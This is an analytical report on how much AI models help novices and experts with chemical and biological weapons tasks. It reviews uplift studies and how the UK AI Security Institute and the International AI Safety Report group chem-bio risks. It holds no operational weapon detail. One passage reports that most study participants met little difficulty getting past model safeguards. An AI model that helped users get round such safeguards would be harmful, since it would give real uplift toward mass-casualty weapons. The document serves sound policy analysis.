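As with any proxy task, the result could overstate or understate the risk. Hong and colleagues split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them, but an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Other uplift studies from 2026

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

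The novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure may overstate how easily they did so, because the researchers inferred it from what people wrote about their work, and someone may run into a refusal without mentioning it.

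Both studies used models from the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain why AI helped novices so much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason, although the two groups of novices also differed.

Neither study measured how much AI helps experts. Anthropic tested this in 2026 in a trial where biologists with PhDs planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with the internet alone, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully viable. There seems to be no published laboratory trial with experts, who would start with many of the skills that the Massachusetts novices lacked.

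The February 2026 edition said that AI seemed to provide "substantially more" help than the internet alone, but that larger studies needed to confirm this. New studies make that judgement more precise but do not overturn it. They support it for answering questions and writing plans. For novices' laboratory work, the largest trial so far, which used mid-2025 models, points to a modest effect at most. Developers have since released several stronger generations of models, and no one has published a comparable trial of those, so the case for precaution still rests on risks that researchers cannot rule out.

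## Do they treat chemical and biological threats together, or single out pandemics?

Both the Institute and the Report group chemical and biological threats together, and neither makes pandemics a separate category. But they publish much more evidence about biology than about what AI adds to chemical weapons, and the findings under headings that cover both are often nearly all about biology.

### The Institute's single team

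The AI Security Institute's research agenda groups chemical and biological threats together. Its examples of the most serious emerging risks begin with "cyber and chemical-biological risks", and the word "pandemic" does not appear in it. The Institute chooses topics partly by their potential for "severe and widespread harm" and partly by whether they threaten national security. These criteria give it a reason to study both chemical and biological threats, because a chemical attack could threaten national security even if it caused far less harm than a pandemic.

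The AI Security Institute has a single team for chemical and biological threats. *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a job advert with a deadline of 6 September 2026, lists virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts, machine learning researchers, behavioural scientists and policy specialists in the "Chem Bio (CB) team", but no chemists. It lists knowledge of the Biological Weapons Convention as an advantage but does not mention the Chemical Weapons Convention. A second advert for the same team, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, is for someone to study biological AI tools and the safeguards that might limit them.

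The adverts are weak evidence of how the team divides its time, because adverts for biologists naturally emphasise biology and the team may well employ chemists. Its biological work seems to go beyond pandemics, since the virologist's post is also open to people who have worked on bacteria or agricultural pathogens.

The published tests lean towards biology too. UK AISI has separate question sets for chemistry and biology, each with its own expert baseline, but there is little chemistry beyond those questions. The Trends Report mentions protocols for chemistry experiments in its introduction, as an example of the Institute's longer tasks, and lists protocol writing in its summary as a milestone for "chemistry & biology". But the caption to the detailed results describes the three tasks as "dual-use biology procedures". The comparison of non-experts with and without AI involved a virus, and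 the design task involved DNA. Two later studies by the Institute, *ReproBAIT* and *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, were about biological AI tools.

Even for its question sets, the Institute reports more about biology than chemistry. It puts a figure on the models' lead over biology experts, but for chemistry it writes only that performance is "quickly catching up". That could mean catching up with human chemists or with the models' own results in biology. The Institute calls its published results a subset, so it may have unreleased chemistry results. But the published finding that models write better protocols than experts is about biology.

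### Headings and diagrams in the Report

The Report's heading for this subject has changed with every edition. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks because there was too little scientific work on them. Bengio and colleagues added chemicals to the heading in January 2025, then left them out of the narrower heading in their October 2025 Key Update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, restored them.

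| Edition | Heading | Pandemics | Evidence specific to chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim 2024 | "Dual use science risks" | No section of their own | None; chemical risks not assessed |
| January 2025 | "Biological and chemical attacks" | Named, but with no section of their own | A drug-design tool that researchers made to increase toxicity; better predictions of how proteins bind to small molecules |
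| October 2025 Key Update | "Biological risk" | Not named | None; chemicals come up mainly in developers' safeguards |
| February 2026 | "Biological and chemical risks" | Not named | A drug-design tool that researchers made to increase toxicity; tools for designing toxins |

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report charts progress on 11 tasks and links only one of them to chemical weapons. Six of the tasks are for language models, and all six concern biological weapons. Four more measure how well models predict the ways proteins bind to other molecules, and the last measures predictions of "common pandemic mutations". The task linked to chemical weapons is predicting how proteins bind to small molecules. Accuracy on that task rose from 42% to 90% during 2024, but the same ability helps chemists design medicines.

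The experiment with the drug-design tool dates from 2022. The February 2026 edition appears to cite the same work, as "one early demonstration", and gives no newer example of the same kind. The report notes that treaty obligations make it hard to study whether AI-designed toxins work, which may partly explain the lack of newer examples.

The diagrams of weapons development also changed. The January 2025 diagram, which the Report's writers made themselves, shows one process for chemical and biological products. The February 2026 diagram covers only biological weapons. It comes from a 2023 think-tank publication about biological weapons, so its narrower scope may reflect that source rather than a decision to play down chemicals.

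Pandemics also became less prominent. In January 2025 the summary at the head of the section mentioned "weapons including pandemic pathogens", but the corresponding parts of the Key Update and the February 2026 edition do not use the word "pandemic". The concern remains, however. The defences in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include reducing the spread of pathogens indoors and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, both of which are most useful against diseases that spread between people.

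### Two remarks about neglected risks

The International AI Safety Report has twice pointed out that testing is lopsided. The January 2025 edition notes that the treaties oblige their members to prevent the development and use of any chemical or biological weapon. It adds that AI risk assessments often look only at pandemic-scale dangers and neglect the "proliferation risks" of chemical weapons and toxins, meaning their spread to more countries or groups.

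The remark reads as a criticism, but the two papers the Report cites give it little support. One is a Google DeepMind paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities, which the Report also lists among studies of AI's role in biological weapons. The other, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), argues that evaluations should put risks such as pandemics first, so it is both an example of the focus on pandemics and a defence of it. Two papers are also too few to establish how often assessments have this focus. The claim is plausible and fits the evidence in the Report's charts, but the criticism seems to be the Report's own.

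The treaties also do not settle how a government or company should divide its testing budget. They ban whole classes of weapon, however many people each weapon could kill, but a government or company with a duty to prevent every such weapon could still reasonably spend more on the ones that could do the most harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the second remark, that chemical risk evaluations have received "relatively less attention" than biological ones. It cites three documents, all from AI companies, which are also among the four sources for its chart comparing models with experts. This evidence best supports the remark as a description of what companies have published. The remark may not hold for classified work, and the report does not explain the difference in attention.

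The 2025 remark contrasts pandemics with chemical weapons and toxins, while the 2026 remark contrasts biology with chemistry. The difference matters for toxins because they come from living organisms, so a tester could count work on them as biological. If every biological test were about contagious viruses and none about toxins, biology would still look well covered under the 2026 wording, but the lack of toxin tests would be clear under the 2025 wording.

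The remark also moved from a passage about which capabilities deserve stricter rules in 2025 to a list of evidence gaps in 2026. In the earlier passage, the focus on pandemics appeared as a choice of priorities that someone might defend, whereas the natural remedy for an evidence gap is more testing.

### The case for grouping

Bengio and colleagues give one reason for the pairing in the January 2025 edition. The materials for chemical and biological weapons are relatively easy to obtain and information about them is widely available, whereas the materials for nuclear and radiological weapons are much harder to get. This is a good reason to separate both from nuclear weapons, but it explains less about why they belong together. Bengio and colleagues then conclude that biological weapons have "taken centre stage" at AI safety summits, although the same reason applies equally to chemical weapons.

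A stronger reason to treat them together is that chemical and biological development share many steps. In the January 2025 diagram, both involve planning, obtaining materials, designing, building, testing, producing and releasing a product, and a language model can advise on several of these steps in both cases. Some scientific models also cover both fields. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures and interactions of chemicals, DNA and proteins, so testers who looked only at its biological uses would miss part of what it can do.

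Testing also runs into the same legal problem in both fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study or publish on how AI could help with weapons could accidentally break national security laws or either treaty, so they often use proxy tasks. The report gives one example from each field, making pharmaceuticals and growing low-risk bacteria. Researchers can design and mark such tests in much the same way in both fields.

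Toxins are another reason to treat chemical and biological threats together, although this reason isn't explicit in either source. They fall between the two fields, so separate chemistry and biology teams might each leave them to the other. A joint team makes this less likely, but it could still neglect toxins by spending nearly all its time on viruses.

### The case for separating pandemics

The main argument for separation is that a contagious disease can cause far more harm than a chemical. Suppose that AI adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a chemical attack that kills 100 people, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million. These figures are invented. The expected number of extra deaths is the added probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

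Chemical attack: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

Pandemic: 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10

The pandemic adds 100 times as many expected deaths, even though it is 100 times less likely. But the comparison depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If the pandemic were another 1,000 times less likely, it would add 0.01 expected deaths, a tenth as many as the chemical attack.

Neither the Institute nor the Report makes this calculation, but other researchers argue for giving pandemics priority because of the scale of harm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) made a version of this argument to the US AI Safety Institute, which had proposed a definition of "chem-bio" AI models. The Center mostly agreed with the definition, but warned that it covered many models that could not cause high-consequence harm, "particularly pandemic-scale harms", and that not all of them would need safety measures. *AI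 and biosecurity* (2024), on the Center's website, calls for mandatory pre-release tests of advanced biological models for capabilities that present pandemic-level risks.

This focus is older than the current concern about AI. Pannu and Inglesby start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as a group, then turn to biologists' decades of work to prevent research from causing serious outbreaks. These sources are not independent, because Inglesby works at the Center for Health Security and is also an author of the 2024 paper that the Report cites. Their agreement shows that the position is well developed, but it is not evidence of a consensus.

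*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a policy designed around pandemics. It would sort biological data into five levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, by how much the data could add to pandemic risk. The vast majority of biological data would fall into BDL-0, which carries no restrictions. Most biologists would therefore be unaffected, which is an advantage over rules for everything "chem-bio". But the policy would do nothing about chemical weapons and probably little about most toxins, because the levels are based on pandemic risk.

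Chemical and biological threats also need different defences, which is another reason to separate them. Tracking infections, for example, does not stop someone from making a poisonous gas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones, and to extend disease surveillance to detect new or deliberate outbreaks sooner. It has no comparable discussion of defences against chemicals, such as controls on ingredients, although the January 2025 edition described restricted access to materials as a key defence against both kinds of threat. The report does not use these differences to argue for treating the threats separately.

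DNA screening complicates this division because it is also useful against some threats that could never cause a pandemic. Many toxins are proteins, so an order for DNA can reveal an attempt to make one. Developers can also train a chatbot to refuse both chemical and biological requests. Grouping the threats therefore makes most sense when assessing what a model can do and which requests it should refuse, while there is a stronger case for separating them when governments plan for the consequences of an attack.

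### Severity or available tests?

The writers' explanations suggest that the Report's emphasis on biology probably reflects which tests exist, rather than a judgement that biological weapons are more dangerous. They left chemicals out of the Interim edition for lack of scientific work. For the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues chose risk areas where significant new evidence had emerged, and the February 2026 edition lists the shortage of chemical evaluations as an evidence gap. The writers don't argue in any of these passages that chemical weapons matter less.

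But which tests exist depends on what companies and researchers choose to study, and the severity of a threat probably influences that choice. OpenAI, for example, applies its "High capability" label to models that could amplify existing routes to "severe harm". UK AISI has found that safeguards are often stronger against biological misuse than against other kinds of harmful request. If developers concentrate on biology because they fear a pandemic most, the Report adopts that priority when it reviews their work, without arguing for it.

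The Institute cannot explain its emphasis in the same way, because it designs its own tests. Its chemistry question set is about as large as its biology set, so it evidently considers chemistry worth measuring. It has not explained why the more practical results it publishes are biological. It may regard biological threats as more severe, have more biologists available, or consider chemistry results too sensitive to release. The two job adverts, both for specialists in biology, suggest that biology will remain prominent. In both, the Institute says the team will "hugely scale" its evaluations and research over the next twelve months.

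None of these explanations implies that AI adds little to the danger of chemical weapons. So few tests have been published that the shortage of alarming results in chemistry is only weak reassurance.
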